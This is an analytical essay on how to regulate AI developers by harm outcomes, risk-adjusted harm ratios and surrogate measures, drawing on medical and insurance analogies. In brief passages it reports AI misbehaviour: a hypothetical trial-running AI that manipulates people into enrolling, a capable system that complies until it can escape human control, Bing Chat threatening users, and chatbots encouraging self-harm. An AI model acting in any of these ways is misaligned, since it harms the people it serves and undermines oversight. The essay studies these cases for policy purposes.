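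Courts can also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, including innovation, and that setting safety standards in advance can reduce this risk. In some situations, they would exempt firms that meet the standards from liability entirely. For AI, this would be a bad policy if the standards turned out to be weak, because victims would lose the right to sue and gain little safety.

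Coglianese and Crum raise another problem, specific to models with many uses. A performance standard requires the regulator to say in advance what could go wrong and how to test for it. This is fairly easy for a model that takes orders at a restaurant. But if the same model starts to answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and a test of its order-taking would not reveal the danger. Liability doesn't require the regulator to foresee the problem, but it leaves courts to decide what a reasonable developer should have foreseen about a model with almost unlimited uses. Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation is arguably the only strategy that can handle this variety.

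They accept that performance standards might still work where a model does a single well-defined job, such as checking legal citations. A regulator could therefore judge a citation checker by its errors, but might still need other evidence about the model it runs on.

A precise numerical threshold also doesn't make a test a measure of outcomes. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. This is easy to check, but it measures answers to a question bank, not what happens to the public.

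### Near misses and smaller harms

Supporters of outcome-based regulation can reply that regulators should judge developers by smaller incidents, which happen more often and leave the company able to pay. Weil proposes punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Those responsible would pay for the injuries and for the much larger risk they took by building or using a system that deceives people.

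This only works if such warnings are common. If people can collect at most M in a single case, and there are k warnings for every catastrophe, the payments can cover a catastrophe of at most k × M. Weil considers values of 1,000 and 10 for k. If we set M at $10 billion for illustration, 1,000 warnings would cover harm of up to $10 trillion, but 10 would cover only $100 billion.

Nobody knows the ratio for AI. Weil himself points out that a more capable system might do what its users want until it had a chance to escape human control, and the worst failures would then come with few warnings. Courts would also have to estimate the size and likelihood of the avoided catastrophe. That estimate is a forecast, so the size of the penalty would depend on a proxy for harm as well as on harm itself.

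Regulators could also count smaller harms for their own sake, such as money lost to AI-assisted fraud. This would give them enough events for useful statistics and include victims the catastrophe laws don't cover. But a developer that reduces fraud has not necessarily reduced the risk of a biological attack, because the two may require different safeguards.

Regulators may also focus on the harms that are easiest to count and neglect the others. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly harmful statements about a group of people, but that models trained this way still show subtler biases in how they describe different people. A regulator that counted only the open statements would record an improvement and miss the subtler biases.

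### Driverless cars and biological weapons

Outcome-based regulation looks most promising for driverless cars. Crashes are visible, miles driven are a natural way to measure exposure, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on what companies choose to publish.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best-known safety record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study is peer-reviewed, although Waymo's own researchers wrote it. It compares the cars with the flawed human drivers they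 would replace, which Coglianese and Crum note is the comparison that matters for policy. A single death, such as the one in Arizona in 2018, can't show whether the cars are safer than those drivers.

Even for self-driving cars, the worst outcome, death, is too rare to measure quickly. The United States has roughly 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to establish from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are less than a quarter of that, so the evidence of safety comes mainly from injuries.

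None of these advantages applies to catastrophic misuse of a general-purpose model. There is no equivalent of a mile, because a million harmless conversations reveal little about the one user who wants to make a weapon. There is also no useful human benchmark, and the attacker will try to hide what he did.

In their own example, Hadfield and Clark effectively rely on an audit measure where their scheme was supposed to rely on outcomes. To license companies that test models for biological risk, they suggest that a group of experts decide whether a company's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. The experts would also decide what "high confidence", "not vulnerable" and "state-of-the-art" mean. They would therefore be judging the quality of a test. Hadfield and Clark don't suggest a maximum number of attacks, which would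 be an outcome measure. Their approach may well be the best available, and they expect the criteria to become more specific over time.

### What AI incident data exist

Most AI harms fall somewhere between a car crash and a biological attack, so better records could make outcomes more useful for judging developers, but the records so far are thin. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, or more journalists writing about it. The count can't separate these explanations because the database doesn't measure how much people used the systems involved. It also omits any harm that nobody noticed or submitted.

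As of December 2026, outsiders cannot yet use mandatory reports to calculate an incident rate for any large developer. Until 2027, California's emergency office doesn't have to publish an anonymized summary of the incidents developers report to it. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. In Europe, developers send their reports of serious incidents to officials, not to the public.

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that what governments know about how advanced models are built and behave is largely limited to what companies choose to disclose. For example, in 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, according to Casper and colleagues.

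Casper and colleagues see the lack of evidence as a reason to require more disclosure now, since a regulator that waits for proof of harm may never get the information needed to prove it. Hadfield proposes a confidential national register in which developers would describe their most advanced models, the tests they ran and the risks they know about. If someone got hurt, investigators could use the register to find out what the developer knew at the time, though it would not show how much harm a model had caused.

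## How can harm rates be compared fairly between developers?

Even with a reliable count of the injuries that each developer's models caused, a regulator would have to divide it by how much people use those models. That corrects for size, but not for who the users are. A chatbot popular with lonely teenagers will probably have more self-harm cases per conversation than one that accountants use for spreadsheets, even if both companies are equally careful. Health researchers face the same problem when they compare hospitals, because some treat sicker patients, and they deal with it through risk adjustment. For AI developers, this would mean correcting each firm's harm rate for differences in exposure that the firm did not cause.

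### Observed and expected harms

A common method compares the harms that happened with the harms that a typical developer would have had with the same users. It has four steps:

1. Choose a unit of exposure, such as a conversation.
2. Sort each developer's exposure into risk groups.
3. Multiply the exposure in each group by a reference rate for that group, and add up the results to get the expected harms, E.
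4. Divide the observed harms, O, by E.

An O/E ratio above 1 means the developer had more harms than the reference rates predict. In an example with invented numbers, the reference rates are 2 harms per million conversations for low-risk users and 50 per million for high-risk users.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk conversations | 900 million | 990 million |
| High-risk conversations | 100 million | 10 million |
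| Observed harms | 7,480 | 3,100 |
| Harms per million conversations | 7.48 | 3.1 |
| Expected harms, low-risk | 900 × 2 = 1,800 | 990 × 2 = 1,980 |
| Expected harms, high-risk | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Total expected harms | 6,800 | 2,480 |
| O/E | 1.10 | 1.25 |

B's crude harm rate is less than half of A's, but high-risk users account for only 1% of B's conversations, compared with 10% of A's. Given the users each company had, B caused 25% more harm than expected and A caused 10% more. A regulator that used the crude rate would wrongly penalize A instead of B.

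The result depends on the reference rates. If the high-risk rate were 40 per million instead of 50, A would score 1.29 and B 1.30. If it were 35, A would look worse than B. Regulators would probably have to get these rates by pooling data from the whole industry. A ratio of 1 would then mean "average", so if every developer were careless, they could all score about 1.

The ratio also weights each developer's results by its own mix of users, so two equally safe developers can get different ratios. Suppose developers A and B each cause 3 harms per million low-risk conversations and 50 per million high-risk ones. With A's mix of users the ratio would be 1.13, and with B's it would be 1.40. A regulator should therefore also compare developers within each risk group, if there are enough cases.

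### The unit of exposure

Regulators can measure harm from driverless cars per mile, but chatbots have no such obvious unit. A companion app whose users spend hours in a single chat would look much worse against other chatbots if harm were counted per conversation rather than per minute. The choice of unit matters because some of the suicides in the news followed thousands of messages between a person and a chatbot.

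In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. In their main example, an exposure is a conversation in which an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a harm is one in which the AI system encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimate that exposures rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful conversations rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

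These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues found no complete data, so they multiplied an estimated number of conversations by the share of bad responses implied by OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore rests entirely on one developer's account of its own improvement, which they applied to the whole industry. OpenAI's percentages describe deliberately difficult conversations, and the company warns that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary use. Even on their own assumptions, Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% weight to the conclusion that use is growing while harm per use is falling.

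They also argue that trends are more reliable than single estimates, because a bias that stays the same from one year to the next cancels out. Trends help a regulator compare a developer with its own past, but they are much less useful for comparing two developers in the same year, because one may search for harm much more thoroughly than the other.

### What to adjust for

A regulator should adjust for factors a developer cannot control, but not for the developer's own choices, because any adjustment that raises the expected number of harms excuses some of the observed ones. The regulator can reasonably adjust for a country's background suicide rate, or for the number of criminals who would like to commit fraud. But if a developer offers a romantic chatbot that urges lonely users to keep talking, the regulator should hold the developer responsible for the resulting harm.

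Suppose 40 million of A's 100 million high-risk conversations were with children whom an ordinary age check would have kept out. Those conversations add 2,000 expected harms, so A's weak age check makes its ratio look better. If the regulator left them out of the expected total but still counted the harms that occurred in them, E would fall to 4,800, A's ratio would rise from 1.10 to about 1.56, and A would look worse than B.

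Developers partly control many of the factors that affect their harm rates. Mengesha and colleagues note that apps offering AI characters are popular with teenagers, and that companies make them engaging by designing them to agree with users instead of challenging them. This design can attract vulnerable users and also make each conversation riskier, so adjusting for the users would partly excuse the design. But a different developer might attract people in distress because its model handles crises well, and without an adjustment it would be penalized for its good reputation. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need to see the company's advertising and product plans as well as its usage figures.

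**Open weights.** A developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what people do with their copies, which seems like a reason to adjust, but it chose to publish them. A reasonable compromise is to count the use of those copies as exposure, but apply the same reference rates as for models that run on a company's own servers. The ratio will then rise if users strip out the safeguards and more people get hurt.

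Use is hard to count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of miles driven as the exposure for autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes, it estimates the number of active installations from GitHub stars (bookmarks for software projects), giving older stars less weight. This may be good enough to show whether use is growing, but many people run software without starring it, and one person can make thousands of fakes. If the real use were ten times the estimate, the developer's O/E would be ten times too high.

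**Capability level.** People can do more damage with a more capable model, and they trust it with more important work. A regulator could set a separate reference rate for each capability level and ask whether a developer was careful for a model at that level. But the developer would then get a larger allowance for harm each time it released a more dangerous model.

It would be better to calculate the ratio both with and without the adjustment. The adjusted ratio is useful for judging safeguards, and the unadjusted one for judging whether the company should have released the model at all. The adjusted ratio is also uninformative when only one company has a model at the top level, because the reference rate for that level then comes from the company's own harms, and its ratio is 1 however many people it hurts.

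### Heart surgeons and sick patients

New York State began publishing each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied how these "report cards" affected elderly patients by comparing changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994.

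Surgeons can decline bypass patients, but hospitals have little choice about which heart attack patients they treat, because these patients usually arrive as emergencies. So Dranove and colleagues followed about 1.77 million heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. They used the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before the heart attack to measure how sick the patient had been.

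After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less sick, relative to other states. Heart attack patients were no less sick than before, so the change came from which patients got surgery. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for all of the increase.

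Sicker patients did worse. Among people who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by roughly half a point. Hospital spending also rose, though this increase was not significant when the comparison was limited to three neighbouring states.

Among patients who had surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had looked only at surgical patients and concluded that the report cards were saving lives. Dranove and colleagues found the same fall but attributed it to healthier patients getting the operations.

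Risk adjustment didn't stop surgeons from avoiding sicker patients, because analysts could adjust only for what was in their records, and a surgeon can see much more by examining the patient. In one survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues' study covers four years at most, and they caution that the long-run effects could be positive and large.

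An AI developer could turn away risky users in the same way. If its chatbot ended every conversation in which someone mentioned suicide, it would probably have fewer recorded harms, but some of those people might turn to a worse chatbot or to nobody. To detect this, a regulator would have to follow everyone at risk, not just the people the company still serves, for example by counting suicide attempts across a whole region.

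Regulators sometimes want developers to turn users away. A regulator should reward a developer for refusing to help a terrorist with a virus, because the refusal makes the terrorist less dangerous. It should be suspicious of refusals that may harm the person turned away, as when a hospital refuses surgery to a patient who may die without it.

### Relabelling users

B could also improve its ratio without turning anyone away, by relabelling low-risk conversations as high-risk. Each million relabelled conversations adds 48 expected harms, so relabelling 10 million raises E from 2,480 to 2,960. B still has 3,100 harms, but its ratio falls from 1.25 to about 1.05 and the ranking reverses, though nobody is any safer. Relabelling about 7 million conversations, or 0.7% of the total, would be enough to match A's ratio.

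Health economists call this upcoding. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays private insurance plans more for sicker members, so the plans gain by recording more diagnoses. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) found that members of these plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have under traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals.

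Private plans might also attract people who really are sicker or healthier, so Geruso and Layton looked at whole local markets. Switching between the two kinds of insurance doesn't change people's health, so it shouldn't change a market's average risk score. If the average rises as private plans gain members, the increase must come from how the plans record diagnoses. In the invented example, raising B's expected harms by 16% would lower its ratio to about 1.08, just below A's.

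Upcoding isn't always fraud. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) cites a definition that covers recording any patient as more complex than one would if payment didn't depend on it. A health plan that invents a disease is committing fraud, but one that searches harder for real diseases may not be. Similarly, an AI developer could honestly build a better detector of distressed users, and its ratio would improve because the detector moved more conversations into the high-risk group.

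Labels can also be wrong by accident. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had placed some adults in the teenage group. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says adults can verify their age to leave that group, but some won't. If teenagers had a higher reference rate, each misplaced adult would make the company's record look slightly better.

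One remedy is to adjust for characteristics that are harder to relabel. In 2024 Medicare began phasing in a new formula meant to depend less on how thoroughly plans record diagnoses. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied the formula to 2021 data and found that it lowered risk scores by 5.8% on average, with large differences between insurers. An AI regulator might adjust for users' verified ages but not for a company's guesses about their moods. This would make upcoding harder but also leave out some real differences in risk.

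Another approach is to check the labels against other evidence. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks private plans by how many more diagnoses they record than other plans in the same area, using data on people who switched from traditional Medicare. The highest-ranked plans less often gave members the treatments that went with their recorded diagnoses, which suggests that some of the diagnoses didn't mean much. In a simulation, choosing plans to audit from an imperfect ranking could recover overpayments faster than choosing at random, if diagnoses were fairly rare and varied widely between plans.

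B's relabelling would leave similar evidence. Suppose B originally had 25% more harms than expected in both risk groups. After the relabelling, its ratio would still be 1.25 in the low-risk group but would drop to 0.65 in the high-risk group. A company that suddenly looks much safer with its riskiest users than with everyone else deserves a closer look. An auditor could read a random sample of the relabelled conversations and check whether they triggered the safeguards B says it uses for high-risk users.

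### Who has the exposure data

Developers publish very little of what a regulator would need for these calculations. One of the most detailed disclosures, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so 0.15% would be roughly 1.3 million people a week.

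OpenAI warns that even small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures significantly, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. If a new definition lowered the share from 0.15% to 0.12%, about 250,000 fewer people a week would be counted as high-risk. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had not published an equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, by May 2026. A regulator therefore couldn't compare even the two largest services using public data.

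The incident reports that state laws require may eventually help with O, but regulators will need usage data to calculate E, and they may have to compel companies to provide it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, did this in September 2025 for chatbots that act as companions. According to the FTC, its orders went to seven companies. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) demanded, among other things:

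- daily and monthly active users, month by month and by age group
- how many chat sessions users have and how long they last, including figures for the heaviest users
- complaints about the chatbot's output, by topic and age group
- how the company checks ages, and which methods it considered and rejected
- how it plans to attract users and whom it targets

With this information, the FTC could try several units of exposure, sort users by age, and judge how far a company was responsible for having so many young users. But the order covers only companion chatbots and US users, and it was for a study, not regular reporting. The FTC may publish companies' confidential answers only in aggregated or anonymous form, so outsiders couldn't use them to work out the ratio for a named developer. The order also wouldn't help much with deliberate misuse, because fraudsters don't identify themselves and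 so are hard to separate out as a risk group.

### Small numbers and unmeasured differences

The invented example has thousands of harms, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between A and B. If the harms were a hundred times rarer, as deaths might be, A would have about 75 harms against 68 expected, and B would have 31 against 24.8. The ratios would still be 1.10 and 1.25, but the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.9 to 1.4 for A and 0.8 to 1.8 for B. A regulator couldn't tell which company was safer, or whether either was worse than average.

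These intervals also assume that harms are independent, which is optimistic when one faulty update can affect millions of people on the same day. Combining several years of data would add cases but mix the current model with older ones that people no longer use.

When cases are few, the role of chance in the results can also change behaviour. Dranove and colleagues point out that a surgeon has more to lose from a few unlucky deaths than to gain from a few lucky survivals, so a cautious surgeon may avoid very sick patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. A developer might likewise stop serving people in distress for fear of one bad year. Regulators could reduce this fear by publishing the uncertainty along with the ratio, and by not ranking companies whose results are statistically indistinguishable.

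More data would not correct for differences between users that nobody recorded. B's users might be poorer or more isolated than A's in ways that the two risk groups miss. If this raised B's true expected harms by 14%, the gap would disappear. A regulator should therefore treat a difference like the one between 1.10 and 1.25 as a reason to investigate, not as proof that one company is less safe. Unrecorded differences would be much less likely to explain a ratio of 5.

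Risk adjustment can't help compare developers on the catastrophes that the American AI laws target. The observed number is zero for every developer, so the ratio of observed to expected catastrophes is also zero, whatever the expected number.

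## When does an intermediate measure stand in validly for harm?

A regulator who wants to know whether a safety rule works has no catastrophes to count, so they have to measure something that changes sooner. Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial of a heart drug may need thousands of patients and several years before enough of them die to show a difference, so they often measure blood pressure or heart rhythm instead. They call such a measure a surrogate, meaning a proxy for inferring an action's effect on a later outcome.

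Much of the theory of surrogates is about when a proxy that predicts harm among today's developers can also show how a new rule would affect harm.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by what it lets researchers infer. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. This works if, once researchers know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome. With A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome:

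P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate also has to carry some information about the outcome, so P(Y | S) must differ from P(Y). (Prentice's own version uses event rates over time, but the idea is the same.)

To see why the criterion works, split the outcome under a treatment a by the value of the surrogate:

P(Y | A = a) = Σ P(Y | S = s, A = a) × P(S = s | A = a)

Under the criterion, the first factor on the right is P(Y | S = s), which is the same for every treatment. The treatment can therefore change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. If it does change the surrogate, the outcome changes too, except in the unlikely case where the changes cancel out exactly.

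For AI, A could be a rule that applies to some developers, S the number of dangerous flaws a developer fixes before release, and Y the harm its model causes. The criterion then requires two similar developers that fixed the same number of flaws to have the same expected harm, even if the rule applied to only one of them. The criterion would fail if the rule led developers to fix the easy flaws first to raise their count.

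Prentice's main example shows how hard it can be to choose a surrogate. Researchers wanted to find out whether breast cancer screening saves lives without having to wait for deaths, so they considered counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside the category have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. But the broader it is, the harder it is to ensure that women inside the category have the same risk whether or not they were screened, which the surrogate also requires.

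A regulator that counts "critical" safety incidents has the same difficulty. If "critical" is defined narrowly, a rule could change the harm from lesser failures without changing the count. Under a broad definition, most of the counted incidents would be minor, so a rule could prevent the worst ones and hardly change the total.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may work as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which act differently. Similarly, hours of testing might be a reasonable surrogate for harm when evaluating a rule that requires more tests, but not when evaluating one that requires better protection of model weights.

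Few measures meet this standard exactly. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A regulator can still use them to look for flaws in a measure, by asking how a rule could affect harm without affecting the measure.

### Why correlation is not enough

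People often defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the outcome. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, explain that a valid surrogate needs a strong correlation and must also fully capture the treatment's net effect on the outcome. They give three ways for the second requirement to fail:

- The measure isn't on the path that leads to the outcome, so changing it does nothing.
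- The measure is on one path, but the treatment also acts on others.
- The treatment has side effects that the measure doesn't pick up.

Tumour shrinkage is an uncertain surrogate for survival in trials of checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but a review by Ritchie and colleagues of 24 randomized trials found only a modest correlation, 0.57, between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be weak or quite strong.

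The first comparison is between patients and the second is between trials. A regulator usually has only the first kind of evidence. It can check whether developers with more safety staff cause less harm, but to learn how a staffing rule affects harm, it would need to compare the results of several such rules.

### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. According to DeMets and colleagues, doctors gave drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year before anyone had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives.

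The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats reduced deaths. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 patients who first tried one or more of three drugs. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had already shown the improvement doctors were looking for.

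After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). The drugs were meant to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

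The drugs suppressed extra beats, but more of the patients taking them died. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, fewer should have died, so they must have done harm in some other way. A doctor who watched only the heart monitor would have missed that harm.

People can also generalize too far from a failed surrogate. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors extended the CAST result from a high-risk group of heart attack survivors to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. A surrogate that fails for one treatment and one group of patients may still work for others.

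### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule it out:

1. Under either treatment, patients with a better surrogate do at least as well as those with a worse one.
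2. The treatment improves the surrogate, or at least doesn't make it worse, at every level.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

If higher values are better and the superscripts 1 and 0 mark treated and untreated patients, the third condition is P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s. This is weaker than Prentice's criterion because it rules out extra harm that the surrogate misses but allows extra benefits. The tradeoff is that the three conditions guarantee only that the treatment helps, not how much.

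A regulator could check much of the first two conditions early, using existing records and a short pilot of the rule. The third is harder to check because that requires outcome data from developers already under the rule, and the regulator was using an intermediate measure to avoid relying on such data.

Even a large randomized trial can't fully show whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*). This may not matter to a regulator who only wants to lower total harm. But it would matter if a rule on chatbots improved the average test result and helped most adults while leaving teenagers worse off.

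### A documentation rule that increases harm

The paradox can happen just because a company has a limited number of employees, even without a toxic side effect. In an invented example, three developers each put 20% of their safety staff into documentation and the rest into mitigation, meaning finding and fixing dangerous flaws. Harm, in arbitrary units, is 100 minus the number of mitigation staff. The government then requires every developer to have at least 16 documentation staff, and total headcount stays fixed.

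| | Small developer | Medium developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety staff | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Documentation staff before the rule | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Mitigation staff before the rule | 16 | 40 | 64 |
| Harm before the rule | 84 | 60 | 36 |
| Documentation staff after the rule | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mitigation staff after the rule | 4 | 34 | 64 |
| Harm after the rule | 96 | 66 | 36 |

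Before the rule, harm equals 100 minus four times the number of documentation staff, so documentation predicts harm perfectly. A regulator who relied on this pattern would expect harm of 36 from each of the three developers under the rule, cutting the total from 180 to 108. Instead, total harm rises to 198, because the small and medium developers move people out of mitigation to comply.

Documentation predicted low harm only because larger developers had more of both kinds of staff. In this example, harm equals 100, minus total staff, plus documentation staff, so at a fixed headcount each person moved into documentation adds one unit of harm. But the regulator couldn't have learned this from the old data, even with a thousand more developers, if all of them had put exactly 20% of their staff into documentation.

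Documentation fails Prentice's criterion here. Before the rule, 16 documentation staff always meant a harm of 36, but afterwards it could mean 36, 66 or 96. The number of mitigation staff passes, since harm is 100 minus that number before and after the rule. Documentation fails even though the developers comply honestly and their new documentation staff do real work.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the small and medium developers hired 12 and 6 new people to write documents, harm would stay at 84 and 60, and the rule would only cost money. If good documents helped engineers avoid repeating old mistakes, the rule could reduce harm, as long as each person who moved prevented more harm by writing documents than by fixing flaws. Only evidence from real companies can show which happens.

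### Combining several measures

A regulator could try to avoid this mistake by using many measures at once. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors developed a method for this called the surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term measures. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes it, the method uses two sets of data. One contains the short-term measures and the outcome, while the other comes from an experiment that ended before anyone could observe the outcome. It works in three steps:

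1. In the first data set, estimate the average outcome for each combination of short-term measures S and background characteristics X. Call this estimate μ(S, X).
2. In the experiment, calculate μ(S, X) for everyone.
3. Compare the average of μ(S, X) between people who got the treatment and people who didn't.

With random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is E[μ(S, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | A = 0].

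The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within the experiment, people with the same background characteristics were equally likely to get the treatment, whatever their outcomes would have been. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** given the short-term measures and background characteristics, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome. This is Prentice's criterion for a group of measures.
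- **Comparability:** the relationship between the short-term measures and the outcome is the same in both data sets.

Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible, since one measure may capture a side effect that another misses. But the regulator also needs data that can separate the measures' effects. In the documentation example, an index of both kinds of staff would contain everything the regulator needs, but in the old data there were always exactly four mitigation staff for each documentation staff member. An index that credited each group with half of the reduction in harm would fit those data perfectly. But it would predict that the rule lowers the small developer's harm from 84 to 66, when the rule actually raises it to 96.

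More measures also help with noise. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, study measures that are imperfect readings of some hidden state, such as a customer's satisfaction. Noise pushes the estimated effect towards zero. In their simplest case, with k equally good measures, the estimate is the true effect multiplied by

kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

where σ_S² is the variance of the hidden state and σ_E² is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, one measure recovers half of the true effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%.

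This assumes the errors are independent. Nine safety scores from the same testing company may all be wrong in the same way, and averaging them wouldn't remove that error. Lal and colleagues also assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the hidden state, so adding measures doesn't make the method valid for a treatment like flecainide, which does harm in some other way.

### What online platforms have learned

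Most of the recent experience with surrogate indices comes from online businesses, which can run thousands of experiments. For example, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short run and the long run. For example, a study of 200 experiments at Netflix found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

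Some effects reversed, often when a company changed how it treated content quality. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had stopped the experiment after a month, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the long-term effect.

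These results are only partly encouraging for regulators, because much of the platforms' success comes from measuring an early version of the outcome itself, such as using this week's visits to predict visits in six months. Participants often found it hard to improve on that with a more elaborate index. A regulator could similarly count this month's fraud losses, but a biological attack has no early version to count, and a safety document isn't an early version of any harm.

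Sigerson and colleagues also conclude that validating an index requires at least some long-run experiments. An index works best for experiments like the ones it came from, and can become outdated as those experiments change. Data from ordinary use are a poor substitute for experiments. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, statistical methods that didn't use the experiment often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes got its direction wrong.

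### What validation would need for AI

To validate a process or audit measure for AI, a regulator would first need to compare developers under a rule with similar developers outside it. Current laws allow few such comparisons. The three state laws are so alike that a company that hires more safety staff to satisfy one will probably use the same staff for models it sells in all three states. Developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from some duties, but they also differ from those above it in many other ways.

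Random assignment would be more informative and could be fairly cheap. For example, a regulator could randomly choose which new models get an extra round of outside testing. But there are few developers, which makes an effect on harm hard to detect. Suppose 10% of developers cause a serious harm each year and a rule would halve that share. A study would need about 435 developers under the rule and 435 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year.

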